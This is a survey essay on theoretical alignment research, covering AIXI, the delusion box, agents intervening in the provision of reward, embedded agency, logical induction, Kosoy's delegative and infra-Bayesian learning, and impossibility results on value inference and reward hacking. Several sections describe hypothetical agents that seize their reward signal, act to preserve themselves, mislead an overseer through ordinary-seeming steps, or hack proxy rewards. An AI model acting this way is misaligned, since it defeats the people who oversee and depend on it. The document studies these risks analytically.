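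Winer writes that nobody has turned anomaly detection into a well-defined conjecture, that he can't say how it would work, and that he doesn't think anyone else at ARC can either. ARC has mostly set anomaly detection aside while it works on explaining why models score well. So the experiments on random networks are progress towards estimating rare failures, but they don't yet help determine whether a model's report about the diamond is true.

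A commenter on Christiano's 2026 post raised a different objection, that alignment isn't a fact about the computation. Following an instruction to the letter can be helpful, negligent or manipulative, depending on what the person wanted, what they had misunderstood and who else the action affects. Even a complete account of a network's calculations would not be enough to determine which it was, because those facts lie outside the network. The commenter accepted that mechanistic explanations could give strong assurance about narrower matters, such as whether a system had opened files it shouldn't have.

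The objection is right that an estimator can't supply its own standard. In ARC's plan, a separate catastrophe detector supplies the standard, and the estimator only has to work out how often the detector would go off. This is enough for catastrophes that a detector can recognise. But a model more capable than its detector might find catastrophic actions that the detector passes as harmless, and then even a perfect estimate would understate the risk. Winer lists "something to align to" as a separate ingredient that ARC still needs, and considers it the most neglected part of the agenda.

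## AIXI and the theory of ideal agents

Theories of ideal agents do not involve a neural network, unlike ARC's estimators, which start from the weights of a particular one. The best-known ideal agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) and developed in a 2005 book.

### The formula

AIXI acts for *m* cycles. In each cycle it takes an action *a* and then receives an observation *o* and a reward *r*. In cycle *k* it chooses its action like this:

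aₖ = arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from the right:

- *q* is a program that might be the world. It takes AIXI's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. *U* is a universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program. The last sum covers only programs that reproduce everything AIXI has seen so far.
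- ℓ(*q*) is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves the program's weight, so AIXI starts out favouring simple worlds. These starting weights are its prior.
- The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the last cycle.
- Each Σ to the left of the brackets averages over what AIXI might see next, and each "max" picks the best action given what it has seen by then.

Suppose only two programs fit the history, one of 10 bits and one of 12. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, so AIXI gives the first world a probability of 80% and the second 20%. It can press a left button, which gives a reward of 0.5 in both worlds, or a right button, which gives 0 in the first world and 1 in the second.

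| Cycles left | Expected reward, always left | Expected reward, trying right first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 59.6 |

AIXI presses the left button when two cycles remain but tries the right button when ten remain, because one press shows which program is the true one and a disappointing result loses only half a point. The formula has no separate term for exploration. AIXI explores when the information is worth more than the reward it gives up to get it.

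The sum that defines AIXI covers infinitely many programs, and some of them run forever without giving any output. No general procedure can pick these out. AIXI is therefore at best "limit-computable", meaning that a computer can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, but nobody can tell when it has settled. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, calls AIXI "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm".

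An earlier account, Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), describes a bounded version called AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs up to *l* bits long that run for at most *t* steps. Its computation time is of the order *t* × 2^*l*. If *l* is 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of text, the computation time is about 10³⁰¹ times *t*. Much cruder approximations can be run, and one learned tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and Pac-Man without being given the rules.

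### Interfering with the reward

In a 2012 article, Hutter considered whether a robot with an AIXI brain would hack its own reward system, as a person might take drugs. He answered "likely no", because the robot would die and lose its future reward, but he pointed readers to a paper that had argued otherwise.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) gave an AIXI-like agent a "delusion box", a device that rewrites the agent's observations using any program the agent supplies. The reward is part of the observation, so the agent can have the box output the maximum reward of 1 in every cycle. Let *P* be the agent's probability that the box exists and *r* the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box gives an expected average reward of at least *P*, while ignoring it gives at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*). The agent will therefore use the box if *P* exceeds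 1/(2 − *r*), and possibly at lower values. This threshold is 67% for an agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 and 91% for one that expects 0.9.

Ring and Orseau argue that an agent that pursues a goal defined by its observations, or one that tries to predict them correctly, would also use the box. A knowledge-seeking agent would not, because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself. They then let the world overwrite the agent's code. The reward-seeking agent now behaves like one that aims only to survive, because it gets the maximum reward as long as its code is unchanged. They call these results "statements" and "arguments", not theorems, and the survival argument covers a special case in which the agent can only become a program that gets no reward.

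Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, asked whether an agent that isn't given a ready-made box would learn to want one. Suppose a supervisor presses a key to send the purchasing AI a reward whenever it handles an invoice honestly. The AI could conclude that it is rewarded for honest handling, or that it is rewarded whenever the key's signal arrives. Both explanations fit every past observation, just as the true capitals and the teacher's beliefs both fit the answer key. The AI can test them by triggering the signal after a dishonest approval. If the reward arrives, the first explanation is ruled out, and Cohen and colleagues point out that no observation can refute the second.

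An AI that had learned this would have an incentive to keep control of the signal. It could always spend more energy on making interruptions less likely. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reports the researchers' conclusion that a sufficiently advanced agent would leave people without the energy to grow food. Hutter helped write this answer, which is much more pessimistic than the one he gave ten years earlier.

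The argument makes these assumptions:

- The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about its surroundings.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty and weighs the cost of an experiment against what it would learn.
- Its way of learning doesn't strongly favour the intended goal over the signal.
- Testing the two explanations is cheap, whichever is true.
- Its possible actions are varied enough that some plan would give it control of the signal.
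- A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat weaker opponents, such as people, in any contest that it is possible to win.

Critics most often dispute the more basic assumption that a trained system pursues reward at all. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen is asked whether reward is "really the optimisation target". For AIXI it is, because reward appears in the formula. In ordinary training, reward is a number that the developers' code uses to adjust the weights. The finished network may have learned to seek that number, or it may only have learned behaviours that earned it during training.

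Cohen and colleagues discuss several remedies, including agents that care only about the near future and agents that imitate people, and raise concerns about each. An agent's goal can also be defined in terms of its model of the world rather than its observations, so that faking a signal doesn't help it achieve the goal. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* concedes that this requires an accurate model, but adds that an agent without one has simpler problems, such as trying to dry its hair with a pistol. A developer would still have to identify what corresponds to "honest invoice" in the agent's model, which is the ontology mismatch that ARC encountered with the diamond.

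### The choice of prior

A program's length depends on the machine that runs it, so different universal machines give AIXI different priors. For an agent that only predicts, the choice of machine hardly matters, since changing it adds at most a fixed number of mistakes. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that for an agent that acts, the choice can determine how it behaves. This undermines Hutter's earlier claim that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible.

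Their "dogmatic prior" works like this:

1. Pick any policy that a computer can carry out. One example is to predict a sequence of bits so badly that only every third prediction is right.
2. Define a world that behaves normally while the agent follows this policy, but pays zero reward forever after the first departure from it.
3. Give this world a probability of 1/(1 + ε), and share the rest among all the usual worlds.

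If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.01, AIXI expects a reward of at most 0.0099 on average from departing from the policy. It therefore follows the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. It gets a third of its predictions right, while tossing a coin would get half right. It never learns that the punishment is imaginary, because worlds with and without the punishment look identical to an agent that never departs from the policy. The bias is also easy to introduce, since any ordinary program needs only seven extra bits to run on the biased machine.

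Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every world and better in some. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal, including doing nothing, because for any policy and any rival, some world gives the policy more reward than the rival. They conclude that AIXI is only a "relative theory" of intelligence. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's thesis, also describes a prior under which AIXI*tl* never acts.

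Leike and Hutter regard these machines as unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Extra exploration would reduce the prior's influence, but it can lead an agent into irreversible harm, which the next section covers.

If the chosen policy is to handle invoices honestly and leave the supervisor's key alone, AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior follows it as long as it keeps yielding reward. So the conclusion that an agent will interfere with its reward signal doesn't follow from reward maximisation alone. It also requires the assumption that the agent's learning doesn't strongly favour the intended goal. The dogmatic prior isn't a practical remedy, because someone would have to write the honest policy before they could write the prior.

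### Agents that are part of the world

AIXI resembles a person playing a video game. It sends button presses, receives pictures, and never has to wonder whether the game might contain the player. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call such agents dualistic. Both worked at MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which later changed its strategy. A real AI is a physical object in the world it acts on, and they list four differences that follow:

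- It has no clearly defined channels for input and output.
- It is smaller than the world.
- It can reason about itself and improve itself.
- It consists of the same kind of parts as everything else.

The usual guarantees for Bayesian reasoning assume that an agent starts with a list of possible worlds that includes the true one, then rules out the others. These guarantees fail for an agent inside the world, because the agent is too small to store even one complete model of it. AIXI's list also leaves out any world that contains another AIXI, because the list covers only worlds a computer can simulate. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) treats this as a basic obstacle to using AIXI where several similar agents interact.

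Even a simple choice can be difficult for an agent that knows its own source code. Suppose the agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note. It looks for a proof of what each choice would earn, and takes the $10 unless it proves that taking the $5 earns more. A proof of the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing" would make that statement true. The agent would take the $5, so the first half would be true. The second half would also be true, because in logic an "if" statement is true when its condition is false.

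By Löb's theorem (1955), if one can prove that a statement is true whenever it is provable, one can prove the statement. An agent that searches for long enough therefore finds the proof and takes the $5. More thinking doesn't help, because the proof is correct. AIXI avoids this problem because its action enters the world from outside, so it never has to predict its own choice.

Demski and Garrabrant divide the subject into four connected problems:

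- **Decision theory** asks what "choosing" means for an agent that is part of what it predicts.
- **Embedded world-models** concerns reasoning with models much smaller than the world.
- **Robust delegation** asks how an agent can trust a more intelligent successor.
- **Subsystem alignment** concerns searches that turn up a solver with goals of its own. The deceptively aligned model that ARC represented with a backdoor is one example.

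The paper surveys these obstacles informally and offers no general solution.

### Logical induction

One of these problems, how to be uncertain about mathematics, has a substantial partial answer. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow such uncertainty. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from the axioms, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) asked what good beliefs look like for a reasoner who hasn't done the calculation yet.

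*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Each day the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for a share in every mathematical statement, and the share is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. Meanwhile a slow process proves one theorem after another. A trader is a polynomial-time strategy for buying and selling shares. It exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no such trader can exploit.

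Sensible beliefs follow because every systematic mistake is an opportunity for some trader:

- **Contradictions.** Suppose the reasoner prices "this program outputs 0" and "this program outputs 1" at 70 cents each. A trader who sells one share of each receives $1.40 and owes at most $1, for a certain profit of at least 40 cents. If the reasoner kept making this mistake, the trader's profits would be unlimited.
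- **Patterns without proof.** Suppose the price of "this digit of π is a 7" stays at 20 cents for ever later digits. A trader who sells one share at a time and waits for each digit to come out gains 10 cents on average per sale. The price has to settle near 10 cents, long before anyone calculates the digits concerned.
- **Beliefs about itself.** The statements can be about the reasoner's own prices. Logical inductors learn what they believe and come to trust their later beliefs more than their present ones, without running into the usual paradoxes of self-reference.

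Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable algorithm meets this criterion, and describe it as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". To set each day's prices, it combines a growing collection of traders and searches by brute force for prices at which they can gain almost nothing. It has no method for choosing which questions are worth thinking about, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes. Replacing the first million days' prices with nonsense wouldn't violate the criterion, so it gives no assurance about any particular day.

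Still, the result applies to reasoners in general. The criterion covers every efficient trader and doesn't depend on how the reasoner works inside. It replaces perfect consistency, which no limited reasoner can have, with a weaker standard that such a reasoner can meet.

### Universal agents that model themselves

Recent work has tried to model AIXI as part of the world. The most direct way is to treat its actions, like its observations, as parts of one sequence that a single program produces. People had usually assumed, without proof, that this fails. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) studied this "joint AIXI" in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* and got mixed results.

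In about the simplest possible world, the agent picks 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes sure of this rule, however long it runs. But an adversary picks these sequences, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose such actions itself. AIXI's prior also assigns some probability to the world simply stopping. A small repair is to share this probability among the possible next observations, which lets the agent learn to predict any deterministic world. Whether it also learns worlds that involve chance is an open question.

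Wyeth and Hutter compare this with more elaborate designs. "Reflective AIXI", which MIRI researchers proposed in 2015, gives the agent and the programs in its list a shared oracle that can answer questions about programs that consult it, so the list can include worlds that contain similar agents. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this version, partly because an algorithm can approximate it better the longer the algorithm runs, whereas finding AIXI's exact best action may be harder still. But it assumes unlimited computing power, and they say it isn't clear how it would treat self-improvement.

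In the most fully embedded models, an agent is only a group of bits inside the world's computation. Orseau and Ring proposed a model of this kind in 2012, and *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) starts from a similar one, in which a universal environment simulates the agent. Wyeth and Hutter accept that the 2012 model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. Removing AIXI's unrealistic boundary around the agent seems to involve a trade-off, since AIXI has many theorems and the models without the boundary so far have few.

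### How much this says about trained systems

The theory has remained relevant through the rise of neural networks because Hutter's formula doesn't mention them. The difference between a reward and what it is supposed to stand for applies to any system that learns from feedback, and so does the question of how an agent should reason about a world that it is part of. Ring and Orseau's threshold depends only on the agent's beliefs and the rewards it expects.

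The results are much less useful for predicting what any particular trained system will do. None of this work shows that training produces networks that come close to maximising expected reward under some broad prior. Even knowing that a system behaves like AIXI would rule out very little, because Leike and Hutter prove that any computable policy is nearly optimal for some universal prior. A prediction therefore needs the prior as well. For a trained network, the closest equivalent is its inductive bias, the tendency to generalise one way when the data allow several, which an algorithm-agnostic theory sets aside.

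The theory still supports conditional predictions, some of which are useful. The 2022 argument gives reason to expect a system to interfere with its reward signal if it plans over long periods to increase that signal, has no strong leaning towards the intended goal and can reach the signal. Developers can't determine from the theory whether a given model meets these conditions. Researchers would have to study the model, for example by giving it a safe opportunity to send itself the signal and seeing whether it does.

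## Regret bounds for agents that can make irreversible mistakes

AIXI earns the most reward on average over all the worlds in its prior, but it acts in only one of them and may do badly there. Vanessa Kosoy, a learning theorist at the Technion, wants guarantees for each world separately. Her *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) updates a research programme she first described in 2018. The programme's goal is a mathematical theory of agents that could be used to prove an AI design is aligned, given stated assumptions. Developers would still have to check those assumptions. Kosoy compares this to a provably secure login system, which fails if somebody uses their birthday as the password.

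The guarantees she wants are mostly bounds on regret. Let *E* be a class of environments. For each environment *e*, let *Bₑ*(*T*) be the most reward that an agent who knew *e* could expect over *T* steps, and let *Lₑ*(*T*) be what the learner can expect. The learner should satisfy:

[*Bₑ*(*T*) − *Lₑ*(*T*)] / *T* → 0 for every *e* in *E*

The regret formula includes environments and rewards but no architecture, so a neural network must meet the same standard as any other learner. Kosoy calls an AI aligned if, judged by the user's own beliefs, it comes close to maximising the user's utility function, a numerical score for how good each outcome is. A regret bound therefore guarantees alignment only if the rewards match that score.

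### Traps

Ordinary regret bounds cover problems in which the learner can try every action without lasting harm. In a multi-armed bandit, the learner picks one of several actions each round. Each action gives a reward between −1 and 1, with a fixed average that the learner doesn't know. One standard algorithm adds a bonus to each action's average reward so far, with larger bonuses for rarely tried actions, and picks the action with the highest total. With *A* actions and *N* rounds, its expected regret is at most 8√(*AN* ln *N*) + 3*A*. For two actions, this bound is about 0.04 per round over a million rounds and 0.0005 per round over ten billion.

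This works because a bad choice does little harm and every action is still available in the next round. Kosoy calls a state a trap if reaching it makes regret grow in proportion to time, whatever the agent does afterwards. The simplest kind is a bad state the agent can't leave.

Suppose a machine has two buttons. In world 1, button A pays 1 a day for as long as the agent keeps pressing it, while button B breaks the machine, which then pays nothing forever. In world 2 the buttons are the other way round. The agent has seen nothing before its first press, so it is equally likely to start with A in both worlds. Even if it never makes another mistake, its expected losses over a million days are:

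| Chance of pressing A first | Loss in world 1 | Loss in world 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 90% | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| 50% | 500,000 | 500,000 |

The two losses always add up to a million, so every learner loses at least half a million in one of the worlds. A longer run doesn't help, because the loss grows in proportion to its length.

Theorists usually avoid this problem in one of two ways. Some assume that the environment has no traps, as the low-stakes setting does for amplification. Others divide time into episodes and either reset the environment after each one or compare the learner only with the best it could have done from where the episode began. Under that comparison, an agent that broke the machine in the first episode has no regret in later ones. Kosoy points out that algorithms with this sort of guarantee for broad classes of environments keep trying actions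 at random, so they eventually enter every trap they come across, which makes them unsuitable for tasks like surgery.

Traps also make planning harder. Finding a nearly optimal plan is NP-hard even if the agent has only a few small, deterministic worlds to consider, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows.

### Asking an adviser

An agent can't learn by trial and error that a state is fatal, so it has to get this knowledge elsewhere. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Kosoy lets the agent hand any decision to an adviser, such as a person. The agent sees what the adviser does and what happens next. Kosoy makes two assumptions about the adviser, and both must hold in every state:

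- She never takes an action that reduces the reward the agent can get in the long run.
- She takes a long-run optimal action with a probability greater than some fixed ε.

The agent starts with a finite list of possible worlds. Each specifies what the actions do and how the adviser behaves. The algorithm then works like this:

1. At the start of each interval, pick a world at random according to its current probability and plan to act as would be best there.
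2. Before each action, check every world still on the list. If there is one in which the adviser would never take this action, let her decide instead.
3. Update the probabilities after each step, and remove any world that has become too unlikely.

The agent therefore acts alone only when the adviser might have taken the same action in every world the agent has not ruled out. The action is then safe if the true world is one of these. In the two-button example, the adviser never presses B in world 1 and never presses A in world 2, so the agent asks her. Her first press shows which world it is, so the agent never needs to ask again.

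The adviser can be much less skilled than the agent. If there are no traps, an adviser who acts at random meets both assumptions, and an agent that always deferred to her would do badly.

Let *h* be the agent's horizon, roughly the number of steps it plans ahead. Kosoy proves that the average regret per step is at most proportional to *h*^(−1/4) and that, with high probability, the agent asks at most about *h*^(1/4) questions, up to a constant factor. If the horizon becomes 16 times longer, the bound on average regret halves and the bound on questions doubles. The agent therefore asks questions on a smaller fraction of steps as the horizon grows, but it must know the horizon in advance to set its parameters.

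Both bounds also grow at least as fast as the 1.5th power of the number of worlds on the list. With ten times as many worlds, the horizon must be at least a million times longer to give the same bound on regret. Any realistic list of worlds would be enormous, so the theorem is a proof of principle.

Kosoy's guarantee no longer applies if the adviser can be manipulated, because its first assumption is that her judgement is good in every state, including those in which somebody has lied to her or threatened her. If she would sign a ruinous contract after reading forged accounts, for example, that assumption is false. The algorithm still gives some protection. As long as the true world is on its list, the agent takes only actions that the adviser might take herself, so it won't forge accounts if she never would. But it could still mislead her through a series of steps that each seem ordinary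 to her.

The second assumption causes a different problem, because "optimal" means optimal for the reward. If the agent could get the most reward by taking control of its own reward signal, as Cohen and colleagues feared, an adviser would sometimes have to help it do so for the assumption to hold. An honest adviser wouldn't, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent whose reward is wrong in this way.

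Under the same rule, the agent can choose among the adviser's actions far more reliably than she does, but it can't carry out a plan that includes a step she would never take. If the best action becomes 10,000 times rarer among her choices, the bound on the number of questions grows by a factor of up to 1,000. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also lists an approach that needs no adviser, in which the agent starts with actions its designers know to be safe and uses what it learns from those actions to find more safe ones.

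### Worlds too complex to list

Delegation works only if the agent's list of models includes the true world, but an embedded agent is too small to model its world completely. If no model on the list is true, Bayesian updating can still make the agent confident in one of them.

In August 2020 Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, proposed a solution in their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis describes the parts of the world that the agent can predict and leaves the rest open. In the simplest version, it is a set Ψ of probability distributions instead of a single distribution. The agent values an action by its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set, and picks the action for which this is highest:

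value of action *a* = min over *μ* in Ψ of E_*μ*[reward of *a*]

Suppose somebody keeps swapping a coin out of the agent's sight. The agent knows only that the chance of heads is always between 40% and 70%. It can bet on either side and wins $100 if it is right:

| Choice | Expected win if heads is 40% likely | Expected win if heads is 70% likely | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | $40 | $70 | $40 |
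| Bet on tails | $60 | $30 | $30 |
| Pick a side by tossing a separate fair coin | $50 | $50 | $50 |

One bet pays $100 if a coin lands heads, and another pays $100 if it lands tails. A Bayesian who thinks heads is 55% likely always bets on heads. The infra-Bayesian agent values the two bets at $40 and $30, and it picks one at random because this is worth an expected $50 whatever the other person does. No single probability of heads can produce the values $40 and $30, since the two would then have to add up to $100.

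People seem to reason like this too. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) describes the Ellsberg paradox, in which people usually pay less for a bet on an urn with an unknown mixture of red and black balls than for one on an urn with 50 of each, whichever colour they bet on.

Learning from evidence is harder with a set of distributions than with a single one. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Somebody draws a ball, and the agent gets $100 if it is yellow. Otherwise the agent can bet on red or black and wins $100 if the bet is right.

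Before the draw, planning to bet on black is worth $67, because the agent gets $100 for any ball that isn't red. Planning to bet on red is worth only $33 in the worst case, when there are no yellow balls. The agent then learns that the ball isn't yellow. If it simply updates every distribution, the worst case for black is now that all 60 balls were yellow, which makes the bet worthless, so the agent abandons its plan and switches to red.

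The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by recording what the agent would have received in cases that didn't happen. Each distribution carries a constant, here the expected value of the yellow prize. A distribution with more yellow balls makes black less likely but has a larger constant. The two effects cancel, so black is still worth $67 and the agent keeps to its plan.

The sets also have to exclude enough possibilities. If any outcome could follow any action, every action has the same worst case, and the theory provides no basis for choosing between them. Infra-Bayesianism still requires correct assumptions about the world, but they can be much less detailed.

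### Results from 2024 to 2026

Regret requires a new benchmark in this setting, so Kosoy compares the learner with the best reward that an agent who knew the correct set could guarantee against the worst distributions in it. For example, if heads always comes up at least 60% of the time, a learner that starts without knowing which side is favoured should eventually win about $60 a toss or more.

Her 2024 thesis proves such bounds for bandits. One example is a city that sets its traffic lights each day. Residents make a fixed average number of trips to the beach and the cinema combined, but the split between the two changes unpredictably and may depend on the lights. The algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data and chooses the one with the highest guaranteed reward. It repeats the best action for that hypothesis until the average outcome lets it discard a substantial part of the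 set. It has to learn the total number of trips but not predict the split. Apart from logarithmic factors, its total regret grows with the square root of the number of days.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) develops a general theory based on a quantity that measures how much an agent can lose when its observations barely distinguish the hypotheses. This quantity determines which classes of hypotheses allow regret to grow more slowly than some power of time with exponent below 1. The paper's algorithm forecasts with a simulated prediction market, much like a logical inductor.

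The theory also covers learning in episodes of *H* steps, with *S* states and *A* actions. Over *T* episodes, the regret is at most *H*√(*S*³*AT*), up to constants and logarithmic factors, compared with *H*²(*SAT*²)^(1/3) in earlier work. With 10 states, 5 actions, 20 steps and a million episodes, the new bound is about a tenth of the old one.

These theorems don't solve the problem of traps. A bandit has no states to get stuck in, and the episodic results assume that the environment resets after each episode. The delegation theorem allows traps but requires a short list of candidate environments that includes the true one. An agent in the real world would face traps without having such a list.

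Work on the agenda continued in 2026. Kosoy's *Ambiguous Online Learning* appears in the *Conference Program* for that year's Conference on Learning Theory. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) describe what they call the first working implementation of an infra-Bayesian learner. The agent stores only the corners of each set, since the worst case always lies at a corner. In an environment with an unpredictable part, its worst-case regret was lower than that of ordinary learners.

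An implementation of an infra-Bayesian agent was tested on Newcomb's problem. Before the agent chooses, a reliable predictor puts $1 million in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and leaves it empty if it expects the agent to also take an open box containing $1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent learned to take only the closed box and did better than agents based on classical decision theories. The code handles only problems with no states and a few possible outcomes, so it doesn't yet show that the approach works at any useful scale.

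### From the bounds to a trained network

Appel and Kosoy proved that a learner with small regret exists, but their algorithm is not efficient. It is still an open question whether any polynomial-time algorithm achieves regret proportional to √*T* in their episodic setting. Fast algorithms exist for ordinary environments with few states, but a room with 100 objects that can each be in ten states has 10¹⁰⁰ states.

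A practical agent would need a prior that favours simple worlds, includes realistic ones and still makes planning fast. Kosoy calls this a "frugal universal prior", and nobody has found one. She thinks that training transformers may already amount to learning with such a prior. She gives research on this idea low priority, partly because many academics already study deep learning theory and partly because a breakthrough could make AI more capable. The link between her theorems and today's models is therefore a conjecture, and none of the bounds is about gradient descent on a neural network.

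Even with unlimited computing power, a learner can't always do well in worlds that are simple to describe. Suppose a terminal gives a reward only after the agent enters a secret 20-digit binary password. This world takes little more than 20 bits to describe and has no traps, but the agent needs about 524,000 attempts on average to find the password. A regret bound that grows only modestly with description length is therefore impossible. Kosoy suggests treating the password as random noise that nobody should expect an agent to learn.

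The theorems also lack a definition of the user's values, because they take the reward as given. Kosoy's proposal for defining them, Physicalist Superimitation, is still informal. In each possible world, the AI would identify all the agents, work out which one is the user, and infer that person's utility function. It could recognise the user as the person who reads its screen and appears on its camera, since no other agent influences it so directly. It would infer the utility function only from the user as they were before the AI started to affect them, so that it gains nothing by changing what they want.

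Kosoy infers a utility function by looking for one that the user's behaviour serves well and that has a short description. The second condition excludes a function that rewards whatever the user did, because describing it takes as much information as describing the behaviour. But she expects the method to identify the function exactly only for users who already pursue their goals perfectly, and they wouldn't need the AI's help. For anyone else, errors in the inferred goals could cancel out the benefit of an AI that pursues them better.

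## Impossibility theorems about values, rewards and verification

Kosoy's plan is to infer a user's goals from the user's behaviour. An impossibility theorem from 2017 limits how well any algorithm can do this. Impossibility theorems are proofs that no method of a stated kind can achieve a stated goal. They are arguably the most durable knowledge about alignment, since they cover algorithms that nobody has invented yet. But each theorem applies only to systems that meet its premises, so developers can avoid its limits by building a system that doesn't.

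### Behaviour does not determine preferences

Suppose an AI watches a manager who approves every honest invoice and rejects every fraudulent one. It knows exactly what she would do in any situation and tries to infer what she values. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives each action in each situation a value between −1 and 1. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, which is a choice of action for every situation. The planner contains all of the person's reasoning, including her mistakes.

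At least three explanations fit the manager perfectly:

| Explanation | Reward for rejecting fraud | Reward for approving fraud | How she chooses | What an AI serving this reward does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | +1 | −1 | takes the highest reward | rejects fraud |
| Anti-rational | −1 | +1 | takes the lowest reward | approves fraud |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | follows a fixed list of actions | anything |

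The anti-rational manager loves fraud but always does what she likes least. She behaves exactly like the rational one, so no further observation can tell them apart.

The theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output that policy, and it doesn't depend on how the AI learns.

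Whatever an AI does on the manager's behalf, there is therefore some reward function under which it falls short of the best outcome by at least half of the largest possible shortfall. For example, if it tosses a coin to decide what to do with a fraudulent invoice, its expected loss is 1 point out of a possible 2 under both the rational and the anti-rational explanation.

The usual remedy is to prefer simple explanations, as AIXI does. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work here. They measure an explanation by the length of the shortest program that generates it:

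- **The opposite reward is almost as simple.** Two minus signs, one on the reward function and one on the planner, turn the rational explanation into the anti-rational one.
- **The indifferent explanation is about as short as any can be.** Every explanation has to generate the manager's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a program that does only that. The indifferent explanation is such a program with a reward of zero attached.
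- **The explanation that people would accept is probably longer.** It has to include how strong each of her biases is, which her behaviour doesn't settle.

Suppose the manager's behaviour takes 1,000 bits to describe, the indifferent explanation takes 1,010 and the correct one takes 1,200. Under AIXI's weighting, the indifferent explanation outweighs the correct one by a factor of about 10⁵⁷. The two minus signs have a smaller effect. If they add ten bits to the opposite explanation, the correct one outweighs it by 1,024 to 1.

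Armstrong and Mindermann prove the claims about the opposite and indifferent explanations for any programming language in which operations such as negation are short. The choice of language is also a problem for AIXI. The claim about the correct explanation is a conjecture, based on evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and that people describe their own values differently when the order of the questions changes. An account of what a person really wants therefore contains information about whoever is judging as well as the person.

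The way around this is to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, a belief about people's values or rationality that can't be learned from observation. A common one is that people usually choose what is best for them and make random mistakes. This goes wrong if the mistakes are systematic. If the manager always approves invoices from a charming supplier, the AI will conclude that she wants to pay him. Kosoy's condition that behaviour must serve the inferred goal well is also a normative assumption, and it excludes the anti-rational manager. People often agree about each other's motives, so they must share some assumptions of this kind, but nobody has written down a sufficient set.

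### Rewards that never conflict

Even developers who know what they want usually train on a simpler stand-in, called a proxy. Reward hacking happens when a system does well on the proxy and badly on the true goal. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines which proxies make this impossible. It calls two reward functions hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise one reward and lower the other.

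One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each room equally, but the proxy gives a reward of 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen. If the robot must choose deterministically whether to clean each room, this proxy is safe because no change in which rooms it cleans can raise the proxy reward while reducing the number of clean rooms.

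The proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random:

| Policy | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always clean the attic and the kitchen | 1 | 2 |
| Clean the attic 60% of the time and the bedroom 60% of the time | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Switching to the random policy raises the proxy reward by 0.2 and costs the owner 0.8 rooms.

Skalse and colleagues consider the set of all policies, including random ones, in any environment with finitely many states and actions. They prove that two reward functions are unhackable over this set only if one of them gives every policy the same score or both rank all policies identically. A simplified proxy that ranks policies differently from the goal can therefore conflict with it, unless one of the two scores every policy equally.

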